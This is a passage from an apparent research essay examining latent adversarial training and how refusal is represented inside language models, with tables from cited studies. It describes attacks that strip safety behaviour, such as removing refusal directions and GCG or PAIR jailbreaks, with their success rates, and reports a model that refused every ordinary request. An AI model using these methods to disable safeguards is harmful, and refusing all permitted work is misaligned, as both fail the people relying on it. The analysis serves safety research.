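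Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured how well a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the activations of ResNet18, an image classifier. Reconstruction was better for the robust versions. The only explanation they could think of was reduced superposition. Another possible explanation is that the robust versions' activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which would make them easier for any dictionary to reconstruct, however many features share those directions. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, which removes differences in scale but not in how variation is spread across directions. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), citing a survey by Shi and colleagues, adds that accurate reconstruction does not establish that the dictionary has found the right features or that the network uses them.

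Researchers also disagree about what robust training does to features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that it drops the features an attacker can most easily overwrite. The evidence comes from the same kind of toy network, with 30 features multiplied by 6 and 70 multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four sparsity levels, while ordinary training dropped none at two of them. This result is unsurprising because the attacker's perturbation had a length of roughly 1 and no weak feature exceeded 0.2. Elimadi also chose the four levels from a range where adversarial training consistently dropped more features.

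*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) argues instead that adversarial training mostly keeps existing features and cleans them. Gradient descent pushes every neuron toward whatever correlates with the label on average, so each neuron also responds slightly to many features other than the ones it mainly detects. This mixture has little effect on an ordinary input, which activates few features, but an attacker can change the input in the direction of the whole mixture at once. The paper proves that adversarial training removes the mixture in two-layer networks trained on simplified data. In deeper image classifiers, it finds that most neurons' weights pointed in similar directions before and after adversarial training.

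The features in their proof are perpendicular, so superposition is not the only source of vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues likewise conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. All 1,000 of their attacks failed on a small artificial classifier with as many dimensions as classes. However, they do not expect superposition to explain every attack on a realistic network.

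The number of features can also rise. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained sparse autoencoders on image classifiers and computed each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. They converted these shares into an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature accounts for 97% of the activation and three others for 1% each, F is only about 1.2. F also avoids a weakness of the measure used in the toy networks, which is based on squared weights, so it quadruples when the weights are doubled.

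Adversarial training raised F when the task was easy or the network large, and lowered it when the task was hard or the network small. F rose to as much as double its original value in networks that distinguished two classes, and fell by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten. Within one ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues point out that a falling feature count therefore can't fully explain why robust image models often seem more interpretable. It is hard to guess which pattern a language model would follow, because the network is large but predicting text is also very hard.

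This theory is also difficult to apply to LAT because the toy experiments attacked the network's input, where an attacker needs interference to reach a feature indirectly. A LAT attacker can move h by ε along vⱼ, which changes the reading of feature j by ε however many other features share the space. Interference may still help the attacker in later layers, so LAT could lead the model to reduce it there, but the toy experiments don't show by how much.

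Even if LAT leaves fewer and cleaner features, people may not recognise them. The toy network in Elimadi's experiment kept features because they were strong. In a language model, a rare but dangerous topic might correspond to a weak feature that people would want the model to keep.

### Becoming robust by enlarging the hidden states

LAT also allows a model to become robust without changing what it encodes. For a linear readout w, the refusal margin under the worst allowed attack is

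min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of w·(h + δ) = w·h − ε‖w‖

because the worst δ has length ε and points directly against w. In the earlier two-coordinate example, w has length 1 and ε is 1.5, so h = (2, 1) has a margin of 2.0 and an attacked margin of 0.5. Doubling h to (4, 2) gives an attacked margin of 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5. The refusal probability under attack rises from 0.62 to 0.92, yet h points in the same direction and encodes exactly what it did before.

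The model can do this without changing its ordinary outputs. If h doubles and w halves, the margin without an attack is still 2.0, but the attacked margin is 2.0 − 0.75 = 1.25, the same result as halving ε. A penalty on changed outputs, such as the KL loss on harmless text, would not prevent this.

Transformers already do part of this compensation, because they typically rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each attention and MLP step. Doubling h leaves the rescaled vector unchanged but roughly halves the contribution of a small δ. The later layers would have to make larger updates to match, which training can achieve by increasing their weights. Since layers only add to the residual stream, enlarging it early also dilutes perturbations at later layers.

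A network can't weaken an attack on pixels by enlarging its hidden states, because the scale of the image is fixed and larger hidden states also enlarge the effect of the perturbation. The same is true of the toy networks. Evidence that adversarial training produced cleaner features in those settings is therefore weaker evidence about LAT, where the model has the easier option of enlarging its hidden states.

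Researchers noticed the problem when they first applied adversarial training to text. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) perturbed word embeddings and warned that a model could make the perturbations insignificant by learning very large embeddings. They prevented this by normalising the embeddings to mean 0 and variance 1. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) normalises the embeddings in its baseline model too, to keep the comparison fair. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) instead sets the perturbation size ε in proportion to the norm of each word's embedding.

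In the LAT experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, the attack also becomes relatively weaker if the hidden states grow while the limit on δ stays fixed. The clipping that Casper and colleagues use does not solve this, because its range is based on the current activations and grows with them. They also tried a distance adjusted for each neuron's range, which gave similar results. If they updated the ranges during training, this distance would remove the advantage of enlarging the hidden states, so the similar results are weak evidence that enlargement was not the main source of LAT's benefits in their experiments.

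The derivation shows only that this route is available. To find out whether a model took it, researchers can measure the lengths of its hidden states on the same text before and after LAT, layer by layer. They can then repeat the attack with ε scaled to those lengths. In the toy example, where w has length 1, the margin is also the length of the shortest perturbation that cancels it, so dividing by the length of h gives a measure of robustness that ignores scale:

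| Hidden state | Length | Margin | Attacked margin (ε = 1.5) | Margin ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), before training | 2.24 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| (4, 2), doubled | 4.47 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.89 |
| (2.6, 1.8), moved along w | 3.16 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.95 |

Doubling h gives the largest margin under attack, but the margin does not improve relative to the length of h. Moving h along w gives a small relative improvement because h then points more nearly in the direction of w. Neither change makes the model better at recognising harm. Robustness to perturbations scaled to the length of h therefore rules out simple enlargement, but it does not show that the representation is concept-like.

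The same caution applies to distances between groups. If the representations of harmful and harmless requests lie twice as far apart after LAT, researchers should also check how much the representations vary within each group. If LAT had simply doubled the scale of all representations, both quantities would double and the groups would be no easier to tell apart.

### Attacks that fail because the gradient misleads them

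A model can also seem robust because the attack misses a damaging perturbation within the allowed ball. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it can miss one where the gradient is almost zero or points in an unhelpful direction. This problem is called gradient masking.

Enlarged hidden states can contribute to it. In the logistic example, the gradient is proportional to 1 minus the refusal probability, which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 but about 0.000000002 at a margin of 20, small enough to be lost to rounding. Some network units also have a gradient of exactly zero whenever they are inactive. Gorton and Lewis added a little noise to each input before computing the attack to reduce this problem.

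A common check compares a weak attack with a strong one. For six adversarially trained copies of GPT-2 Small, Elimadi required the losses under one-step and ten-step attacks to be within 0.10 nats of each other (nats are the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Two of the six failed. If the loss rises smoothly within the ball, extra steps should add little, so a small gap is reassuring. But the gap would also be small if the gradient were equally misleading for both attacks.

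To avoid mistaking a failed search for robustness, researchers can start the attack from many random points and try perturbations that worked on another model. They can also keep increasing ε. An attacker who can overwrite the whole hidden state should nearly always succeed, so if PGD still fails at a very large ε, the search is probably inadequate.

### Choosing a comparison model

The most important control is a copy of the model that goes through the same training without perturbations. It should start from the same checkpoint and train on the same examples, in the same order, for the same number of steps. Elimadi did this with a billion tokens of text. For LAT against jailbreaks, the equivalent control is refusal training with the same losses and no perturbations. Comparing a LAT model only with the original chat model would not separate the effect of the perturbations from the effect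 of training on thousands of extra refusals.

A second copy is trained with random perturbations of the same length, as in Casper and colleagues' control, to test whether the attacker's choice of direction matters. If random perturbations changed the hidden states in the same way as LAT, the change would be a general effect of training with noise. Miyato and colleagues made a similar comparison for classifying film reviews, and every version of adversarial training beat every version with random noise.

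Each kind of training also needs several random seeds, since networks that perform equally well can arrange their features differently. Stevinson and colleagues trained small classifiers, all more than 95% accurate. When the input features were uncorrelated, an attack designed for one network worked on another only 5% of the time. When the features were strongly correlated, it worked 98% of the time because the networks had learned almost the same arrangement. A single pair of models therefore cannot show whether a difference comes from LAT or from the random seed.

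What the seeds vary also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues report averages over three seeds for their jailbreak results. Elimadi trained three sparse autoencoders on each of the two main models but only one model per training setting, so the results show how much the dictionary varies but not how much the model would vary if retrained. Elimadi also repeated the comparison with a second collection of text, which provides some reassurance.

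Finally, the models should be about equally good at the task under study. A damaged model may have fewer active features because it has lost abilities, so the Llama model that Assogba and colleagues damaged with LAT would be a poor choice for studying whether LAT makes features clearer. Elimadi required every model to stay good at one language task, working out which of two named people receives something, and based the main comparison on that task. The adversarially trained model was worse at a second task, comparing years, so Elimadi treated those results only as supporting evidence.

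## Measuring how refusal is represented

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examines how LAT changes the difference between a model's hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. It measures how much of that difference lies along one direction, along two, and across many. A difference that lies along one direction should be easy to find and remove. The result depends on how researchers set up the calculation.

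### From prompt pairs to variance shares

1. Pair each harmful request with a harmless one and run both through the model.
2. Record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, at one layer, and subtract the harmless state from the harmful one. With 100 pairs and 4,096 coordinates, the differences form a matrix with 100 rows and 4,096 columns.
3. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to the matrix.

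SVD finds a set of perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the data they account for. The top direction captures as much of the total squared length of the rows, or energy, as any single direction can. The next captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The energy along direction *i* is the square of its singular value σᵢ, so its share of the total is

qᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

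The stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the top component:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁² = 1 / q₁

It equals 1 if every difference lies along the same line, and it rises as the top direction accounts for less.

Suppose four pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). The energy is 4 × 9 = 36 along the horizontal axis and 4 × 1 = 4 along the vertical axis, so the shares are 90% and 10% and the stable rank is 40/36 = 1.11. The average difference, which is the refusal direction, is (3, 0). If researchers subtract this average from every row before applying SVD, a step called centring, the rows become (0, 1) and (0, −1). The top component is then vertical and holds 100% of the energy, because centring has removed the refusal direction and left only the variation between pairs.

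Without centring, the total mixes several things. If the two requests in a pair have nothing to do with each other, then approximately

average squared length of a difference = ‖r‖² + spread of harmful states + spread of harmless states

where r is the refusal direction before scaling and each spread is the average squared distance from the group's mean. When the groups are far apart, the top component mostly reflects r. Lower components mostly reflect variation within the groups, which could come from the topic, wording or length of the requests and need not involve refusal.

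### Llama 2 before and after LAT

Abbas and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 2 7B chat: the ordinary chat model, one they trained with untargeted LAT, and one with embedding-space adversarial training. For LAT, they perturbed the residual stream at layer 4, the layer Casper and colleagues had chosen for the same model. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The pairs were not matched by subject. For example, one pairs a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities with a request for three tips on staying healthy.

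| Model | Top component | Second component | All others | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 45.8% | 2.02 |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 51.4% | 2.29 |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 26% | 1.85 |

The stable ranks are converted from the published shares, on the assumption that these are shares of the squared singular values, which is what "explained variance" normally means. If they were shares of the singular values themselves, the stable rank would be at least 1.13 for the LAT model and at most 1.10 for the ordinary one, which would reverse their order.

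In a forum summary, the team wrote that LAT encodes refusal in a "more distributed way", but in the paper they call the encoding more concentrated. Both descriptions fit the same plot. The ordinary model has one tall bar and a negligible second, while the LAT model has two substantial ones, so refusal seems to have spread from one direction to two. But the top two directions together hold 74% of the energy after LAT, compared with 54% before, so refusal also seems to have become more concentrated.

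The participation ratio, 1 / (q₁² + q₂² + …), takes every component into account and equals the number of components when all have the same share. Whatever the sizes of the smaller components, the ratio is at most about 3.0 for the LAT model, at least 3.7 for the ordinary model, and at least 4.6 for the embedding-space model. Over the whole spectrum, "concentrated" is therefore the better description of the LAT model's refusal representation, though it is concentrated in two directions.

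The most striking result is the second component's growth from about 5% to 20%. The top component rose from 49.4% to 54%, which is less than the gap between the two models without LAT. The paper gives no confidence intervals for any of the shares, and with one training run of each kind, a rise this small could easily come from differences between runs or the choice of prompts.

It isn't clear what the second component represents. Energy grows with the square of length, so a few unusual prompts can have a large influence. Suppose 99 of the differences have length 1, and one has length 5 and points in a direction that none of the others share. That one difference contributes 25 of the 124 units of energy, or about 20%. Abbas and colleagues could check for this influence by removing prompt pairs one at a time, or by reading the requests that lie furthest along the second component.

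Shares also leave open what grew and what shrank. There are two simple ways to get from the ordinary model's shares to those of the LAT model:

- The smaller components kept their size, while the top component became 1.4 times as long and the second 2.7 times as long.
- The top component kept its size, while the energy in the smaller components fell by almost half.

The first would suggest that LAT pushed harmful and harmless states further apart, which makes refusal harder to remove but no better at tracking harm. The second would suggest that the hidden states within each group had become more alike, perhaps because the model had discarded irrelevant detail, though it might have discarded useful detail too. Scaling up every hidden state equally would leave the shares unchanged, so it can't explain the result. Researchers would need the singular values themselves, divided by the typical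 length of a hidden state, to tell the remaining possibilities apart.

The team also plotted the hidden states along their two main directions of variation at layers 1, 2, 8 and 20. Harmful and harmless requests overlapped more in the LAT model than in the other two, and separated only in later layers. This had led the team to expect SVD to show a less concentrated refusal direction, but it showed a more concentrated one. The two results seem to conflict, but the plots show only the directions along which the states vary most, and the groups could overlap completely there and still be perfectly separable along another direction. A probe at each layer would better test whether they are separable.

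Abbas and colleagues suggest that the perturbations make the model explore more of its hidden space and so learn a more comprehensive representation of refusal. They point out that the LAT model's refusal direction is the most effective one for switching refusal off. The study can't isolate the effect of the perturbations because it has no copy of the model trained on the same data without them. The embedding-space model is the closest control, and its shares moved in the opposite direction. The paper also omits the layer used for the SVD, whether the team centred the differences, the fine-tuning data and the size of the perturbations. Without centring, the top component is probably close to the refusal direction, but with centring, both leading components describe variation among the pairs. In that case, the table is a poor measure of how strongly the model separates harmful requests from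 harmless ones.

### Attacks on text instead of hidden states

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked refusal during R2D2, which trains a model against adversarial text that GCG keeps updating. They trained Mistral-7B for 500 steps with R2D2 and, separately, for 500 steps with plain fine-tuning on ordinary conversations.

At several points in training, they computed the difference between average hidden states on harmful and safe prompts, for each of the last five token positions and a range of layers. They then looked for the best direction for controlling refusal. A direction scored well if adding it moved safe prompts toward refusal and removing it moved harmful prompts toward compliance. They excluded any direction whose removal changed the model's outputs on safe prompts too much (a KL divergence above 0.10). For R2D2,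 the results were:

| Training step | Layer of best direction | Score | Attacks that succeed | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (reference) | 24 | 1.91 | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 23 | 1.94 | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 24 | 1.84 | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 0 | 1.13 | 3.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 0 | 1.07 | 25.0% | 22.8% |

At step 50, the model was robust because it refused everything. It gave no useful answer to any of 60 ordinary requests. By step 500 it was more helpful but easier to attack, and newly generated GCG attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time.

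The evidence only partly supports Lan and colleagues' description of the move from layer 24 to layer 0 as a relocation of the direction that controls refusal. Directions in late layers could still separate harmful from safe prompts at step 500, but fewer of them passed the limit on side effects. The part of the score that measures how well a direction induces refusal fell from about 0.97 to 0.20, so the direction at layer 0 was the best of a weak set. Removing a refusal direction should make the model refuse less, but removing this one at step 500 raised refusals of safe prompts from 22.8% to 36.4%, and removing three directions at that layer raised them to 96.8%.

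The number of dimensions representing refusal hardly changed as robustness rose and fell. The team measured this with effective rank, which is Bereska and colleagues' effective number of features computed from the energy shares qᵢ instead of activation shares. Effective rank stayed between 1.23 and 1.27 throughout both kinds of training, and the top component always held at least 95% of the energy.

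These values are lower than those for Llama 2, but the two sets aren't directly comparable because they come from different kinds of matrix. Each row in Abbas and colleagues' matrix is one pair of prompts, while each row in Lan and colleagues' is an average over many prompts at one layer and position. Averaging removes most of the variation between prompts, and neighbouring layers have similar averages because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Averages from later layers are also longer vectors, so they dominate the total. One would therefore expect such a matrix to have an effective rank near 1, and that rank might not change even if the representations of individual prompts changed a lot.

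Lan and colleagues also measured how far the refusal directions had rotated since an early reference point. They took the three leading directions at each time and computed the largest angle between the two sets. At step 500 this angle was 42.6° for R2D2 and 53.3° for plain fine-tuning. The model with more rotation was less robust, as the same set of saved attacks succeeded 57.8% of the time against plain fine-tuning and 25.0% against R2D2. The angles are weak evidence because the second and third directions together account for less than 5% of the energy, so the largest angle may mostly reflect noise in them. There was also only one run of each kind, and plain fine-tuning lacked both R2D2's attacks and its losses on harmful requests.

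*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) did find a link between drift and safety when it fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten harmful examples. As the subspace spanned by the model's refusal directions rotated away from its original position, attacks succeeded more often. The two results are compatible. Training a model to comply with harmful requests disrupts its refusal directions, so drift and harm increase together. But an angle measures only how far the directions have moved, and other training could rotate them by 40° and leave refusal stronger.

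### Geometry that comes from the training data

A model's refusals often begin in the same few ways, such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". Labunets (2026) argues in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that this repetition is one reason refusal lies along so few directions.

The argument starts from the loss on the first token of a refusal. Each token k in the vocabulary has a vector wₖ, and the model's score for that token is the dot product of wₖ with the final hidden state, plus a constant. If the refusal begins with token r, gradient descent favours moving the hidden state in the direction

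w_r − Σ pₖwₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the model currently gives to token k. When every refusal starts with "I", w_r is the same for all harmful prompts, so training pulls their hidden states toward a shared direction. With varied openings it pulls them toward different ones.

Labunets makes this precise for a matrix with one row per training example, where each row has a 1 in the column for the refusal's first token and 0 elsewhere. The stable rank of this matrix is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common first token, so it is 1 if all the refusals begin with the same token and 16 if they are split evenly among sixteen first tokens. The hidden states do not match this value exactly, because the model's existing predictions and its other layers also affect the gradient.

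To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The training involved no attacker and used refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, depending on the model. Labunets compared the models when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Models trained on more varied openings had hidden states with a higher stable rank, and ablating a single refusal direction removed fewer of their refusals.

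If the LAT training data contained many refusals with the same opening, the text alone could lower the stable rank and explain differences between a LAT model and an ordinary one. But if Abbas and colleagues used the same data for embedding-space training, repeated openings should have lowered that model's stable rank too, and it rose. They don't describe the data, however, and they adjusted the training settings for each method. Researchers could easily test the explanation by training a copy on the same text without perturbations and checking whether the second component sorts requests by how the model begins its refusal.

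The training objective can also change the refusal direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests using three methods: imitating example answers, imitating answers that first reason about safety, and learning to prefer one answer to another. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. Training on safety reasoning produced the most distinct direction in all three models.

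Nguyen and colleagues also measured the length of the refusal direction at each layer, divided by the average length of the hidden states there to correct for differences in scale. In Llama and Qwen, this relative length peaked at around layers 22 to 30 after two of the methods, but rose gradually through the network after training on reasoning. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because preference training needs pairs of answers and so used a different set of prompts. Still, refusal geometry can change greatly without adversarial training, so finding such a change after LAT is weak evidence that the perturbations caused it.

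### What geometry cannot show

Stable rank depends on the prompts as well as the model. In another experiment, Labunets left OLMo 2 unchanged and measured stable rank on different sets of 80 harmful prompts that it refused. Stable rank was higher for sets whose reference answers had more varied openings. Joad and colleagues found that the directions for safety refusals cluster together, apart from those for requests that are underspecified or beyond the model's abilities. A test set that included all these kinds of request would probably make refusal look higher-dimensional, even in the same model. Comparisons between models therefore need identical prompts, and preferably several sets of them.

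Stable ranks from different studies are not comparable either, even when the studies use the same definition. Labunets subtracts the average harmless state from each harmful state, while Abbas and colleagues subtract a different harmless state from each. Suppose that ‖r‖² is 10 and that harmful and harmless states each have a spread of 5, scattered thinly over many directions. Subtracting individual states gives a total of 20 and a stable rank of about 2. Subtracting the average removes the harmless spread, so the total is 15 and the stable rank is about 1.5.

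The number of dimensions is also a poor guide to how many of them the model needs. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that ablating one direction was enough to break refusal in four chat models, although other researchers had found several refusal-related features in such models. They then trained two versions of Llama-3-8B while repeatedly finding and ablating refusal directions. In the first version they ablated only the latest direction each time, and in the second they ablated all the directions found so far. Five of the ten directions found in each version clearly caused refusals when added. But when they ablated all ten, the first version complied with 97% of harmful requests, while the second, which had a backup way to refuse, complied with 1%.

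According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), one dimension is enough to control safety refusals reliably, but several distinct directions work about equally well. A low stable rank therefore doesn't identify a unique refusal direction. Labunets adds that stable rank doesn't measure the strength of the refusal signal or its causal effect, so a layer can have a high stable rank but little influence on refusal.

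SVD separates harmfulness from refusal no better than a difference of means does. A safety-trained model refuses nearly all AdvBench requests and answers nearly all Alpaca ones, so LAT might have strengthened the representation of either harmfulness or refusal. Researchers would have to include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses to find out which.

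## Testing what refusal depends on by removing directions

Geometry shows how harmful and harmless requests differ inside a model, but not which of those differences the model uses when it refuses. Removing a direction, called ablation, tests this more directly. If the model then stops refusing but otherwise works normally, its refusals depended on something along that direction. If it still refuses, it has another way to do so.

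Neither result shows what the direction represents. Ablation might stop refusals by removing a representation of harmfulness, the decision to refuse or the tone of an opening sentence. It might also create an unnatural hidden state that disrupts later layers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* therefore treats ablation as a test of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not as proof that the direction mediates it.

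### Whose direction to remove

After LAT, researchers can remove a direction computed from the LAT model itself to test whether its present refusals depend on a single direction. They can also remove a direction computed from the original model to test whether the LAT model still uses the old mechanism.

The results can differ if training rotates the direction, which is why ReFAT keeps recomputing it. Suppose the refusal signal has strength s along a unit vector u, and researchers remove a unit vector v at an angle θ to u. The signal left along u is

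s − s cos²θ = s sin²θ

At 20°, only 12% of the signal survives, but at 60°, 75% does.

Transferring a direction also requires the two models to use the same coordinates. Fine-tuned copies of one model largely do because they start from the same weights, but separately pretrained models do not. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore applies a rotation before testing one model's direction on another. In that study, removing each model's own direction doubled vulnerability to plain harmful requests in all twelve models.

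Fine-tuning can also change the layer at which researchers find the best refusal direction. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) adds a refusal direction to make a fine-tuned model safer. After testing several combinations of direction and layer on Llama 2, it applies the original model's direction at the layer found best for the fine-tuned model.

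### Three versions of Llama 2

Abbas and colleagues removed both kinds of direction from their three versions of Llama 2 7B chat. They computed the directions at layer 14 of 32 and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused. The table gives refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals, so higher numbers mean more resistance:

| Model | Own direction removed | Ordinary model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
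|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 20.4% (16.9–23.9) | Same as own | 10.8% (8.1–13.4) |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% (33.9–42.3) | 24.0% (20.4–27.7) | 13.7% (10.7–16.6) |
| LAT | 16.9% (13.7–20.1) | 25.8% (22.0–29.5) | Same as own |

The team concludes that LAT left the model more vulnerable to removal of its own refusal direction than either the embedding-space-trained model or the ordinary model. The evidence supports the first comparison but not the second. The intervals for the LAT and ordinary models overlap, which doesn't rule out a real difference, but the estimated difference is only 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 8 if the samples are treated as independent. A paired comparison of the same 520 requests would be more precise, but it still couldn't account for variation between training runs.

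Of the directions tried, the LAT model's reduced refusals most in all three models. This complicates the comparison in the first column, where each model loses a different direction and the LAT model loses the most effective one. When all three models lose the same direction, the LAT model refuses most often. An attacker who could try both directions and keep the better one would reduce refusals to 10.8% in the ordinary model, 13.7% after embedding-space training and 16.9% after LAT. By that measure LAT was the most resistant, although all three models were easy to attack.

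One possible reason is that the LAT model's direction contains less information irrelevant to refusal. AdvBench and Alpaca requests also differ in topic and style, and these differences tilt the difference of means away from whatever controls refusal. Ablating a tilted direction removes less of the refusal signal, as the formula above shows. If LAT reduced the tilt, it made the direction more selective, which would be a step toward a concept-like representation. Abbas and colleagues could test this by pairing requests on the same topic and measuring what each ablation changes besides refusal.

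Ablation was most effective at layer 14 in all three models, so LAT doesn't seem to have moved refusal to another part of the network. Ablation at layers 2 to 4 made the LAT model give unusually many invalid responses, which shows that a model can stop refusing without giving a usable answer. The paper doesn't report refusal rates before ablation, so it is unclear how much ablation reduced refusal in each model.

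The models' resistance to having their own refusal directions removed follows the order of their stable ranks, with LAT lowest and embedding-space training highest. Three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and the match disappears when the LAT model's direction is removed from all three. Labunets provides better evidence of a link, from models that differed in how varied their training refusals were. But Labunets also compared versions of OLMo 2 1B released after successive training stages. The version released after supervised fine-tuning had a similar stable rank to later versions, yet ablation removed far fewer of its refusals, so stable rank can't be the only thing that determines resistance.

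### Refusal feature ablation before and after ReFAT

Yu and colleagues measured harmful answers instead of refusals, so lower numbers are safer here. They set the refusal component to its harmless average and averaged the verdicts of three automated judges. Each cell gives the rate of harmful answers without and then with ablation:

| Further training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
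| None | 10.4% → 53.3% | 41.1% → 85.6% | 28.7% → 92.8% |
| Refusal training | 4.9% → 50.8% | 13.5% → 70.0% | 5.1% → 44.2% |
| R2D2 | 4.8% → 43.9% | 5.6% → 44.6% | Not tested |
| Embedding-space training | 7.4% → 36.5% | 9.7% → 67.2% | 4.4% → 64.4% |
| Targeted LAT | 3.3% → 45.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ReFAT | 7.6% → 10.4% | 5.8% → 21.1% | 5.2% → 18.8% |

With the refusal direction ablated, targeted LAT reduced Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 53.3% to 45.0%, but it reduced the rate by a similar amount without ablation. Ablation raised the rate by about 43 points before LAT and 42 points after it, so in this test the LAT model depended on its refusal direction about as much as the original model. After ReFAT, ablation raised the rate by only 3 points.

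Depending on one direction for refusal is different from being vulnerable to jailbreaks. GCG attacks succeeded less often against the LAT model (9.1%) than against the ReFAT model (13.3%), but PAIR attacks succeeded more often against the LAT model (20.7%) than against the ReFAT model (11.5%).

### Conflicting results for Llama 3

Two later studies also removed refusal directions from Llama 3 8B after LAT. Coalson and Hong used both a difference of means and a direction found by gradient descent. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, compared the LAT model's own direction with the original model's. All three teams probably tested the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, but their rates of harmful answers differ widely:

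| Study | Direction removed | Original model | After LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Difference of means, set to harmless average | 53.3% | 45.0% |
| Coalson and Hong | Difference of means | 92.0% | 51.5% |
| Coalson and Hong | Found by gradient descent | 93.0% | 23.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | Model's own difference of means | 92.5% | 91.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | Original model's difference of means | 92.5% | 87.5% |

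The studies used different requests and judges, which may explain part of the spread in their results. Even so, the results for the original model suggest that Yu and colleagues' ablation is a relatively weak attack, so a stronger one might also push ReFAT's figure above 10.4%. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

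Their gradient search should find a direction at least as damaging as a simple average, but on the LAT model the direction it found was less than half as effective. The search evidently missed a better attack, so its low success rate is weak evidence that the model is robust.

LAT's effect also varied between models in Coalson and Hong's tests. With the difference of means removed, LAT reduced harmful answers from 66.5% to 7.0% in Llama 2 7B and from 60.0% to 0% in Gemma 2 9B, but only from 91.0% to 56.5% in Gemma 2 2B. The Llama 2 result may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse, since that model answered only 10% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 72% before LAT. This explanation works less well for Gemma 2 9B, which still answered 74% of them.

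*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that targeted LAT gives incomplete protection because each round of training exposes the model to only one narrow kind of failure. In its experiments, models trained on a varied set of interventions were more likely to refuse than models trained with targeted LAT when both were tested on a larger collection of interventions. The varied training had an advantage in this comparison because its interventions came from the same collection.

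### A spread-out concept, a backup route or a habit

A model that still refuses after ablation could be doing so in several ways:

- It may represent harm along many directions, so that removing one leaves most of the information intact. Refusals should then decline gradually as researchers remove more directions.
- It may have a backup route that produces refusals when the main one fails. Refusals should then continue until researchers disable the backup too.
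- It may have learned a habit of refusing whenever its hidden states look ablated. It should then also refuse harmless requests under ablation.

A model could easily learn such a habit from ReFAT, which ablates only harmful requests during training, so the correct response to an ablated state is always a refusal. If the code subtracts the difference between the averages at every layer, the subtractions also accumulate, which could make the ablated state easier to recognise. The simplest check would be to ablate harmless requests in a ReFAT model and see whether it refuses them, but Yu and colleagues report no such test.

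ReFAT lowered PAIR's success rate against Llama 3 from 29.9% to 11.5%, whereas ordinary refusal training hardly helped. PAIR doesn't ablate any directions, so the model must have learned more than a response to artificial ablation. But Yu and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks also weaken the refusal direction, so a learned response to a weak refusal signal could still explain the improvement.

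The ReFAT model's answers under ablation look more like they come from a backup route. In the examples that Yu and colleagues give, both the original and ReFAT models begin in a playful tone, but the original then complies and the ReFAT model then refuses. Ablation still alters how the ReFAT model's answer begins, but something later restores the refusal.

The ReFAT model still failed on some other prompts. One GCG prompt, which included a request for Italian, led it to apologise in Italian and then write code for a web attack. Another elicited harmful advice in colloquial English. Yu and colleagues attribute such failures to the narrow style of the instructions they used to compute the refusal direction. If ReFAT had produced a concept of harm that people would recognise, it should have carried over to other languages and registers, so these failures are evidence that it did not. The evidence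 is weak because two selected examples don't show how often the model fails, and the adversarial text could have worked for reasons unrelated to language.

### What DeepRefusal reveals about relocation

Xie and colleagues' method, DeepRefusal, also trains a model to refuse under ablation, but it computes one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. It removes that direction at random layers and token positions, each chosen with probability *p*. It also trains the model to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. In the loss as written in the paper, ablation applies to harmless requests too, so the model can't simply refuse whenever the direction has been removed.

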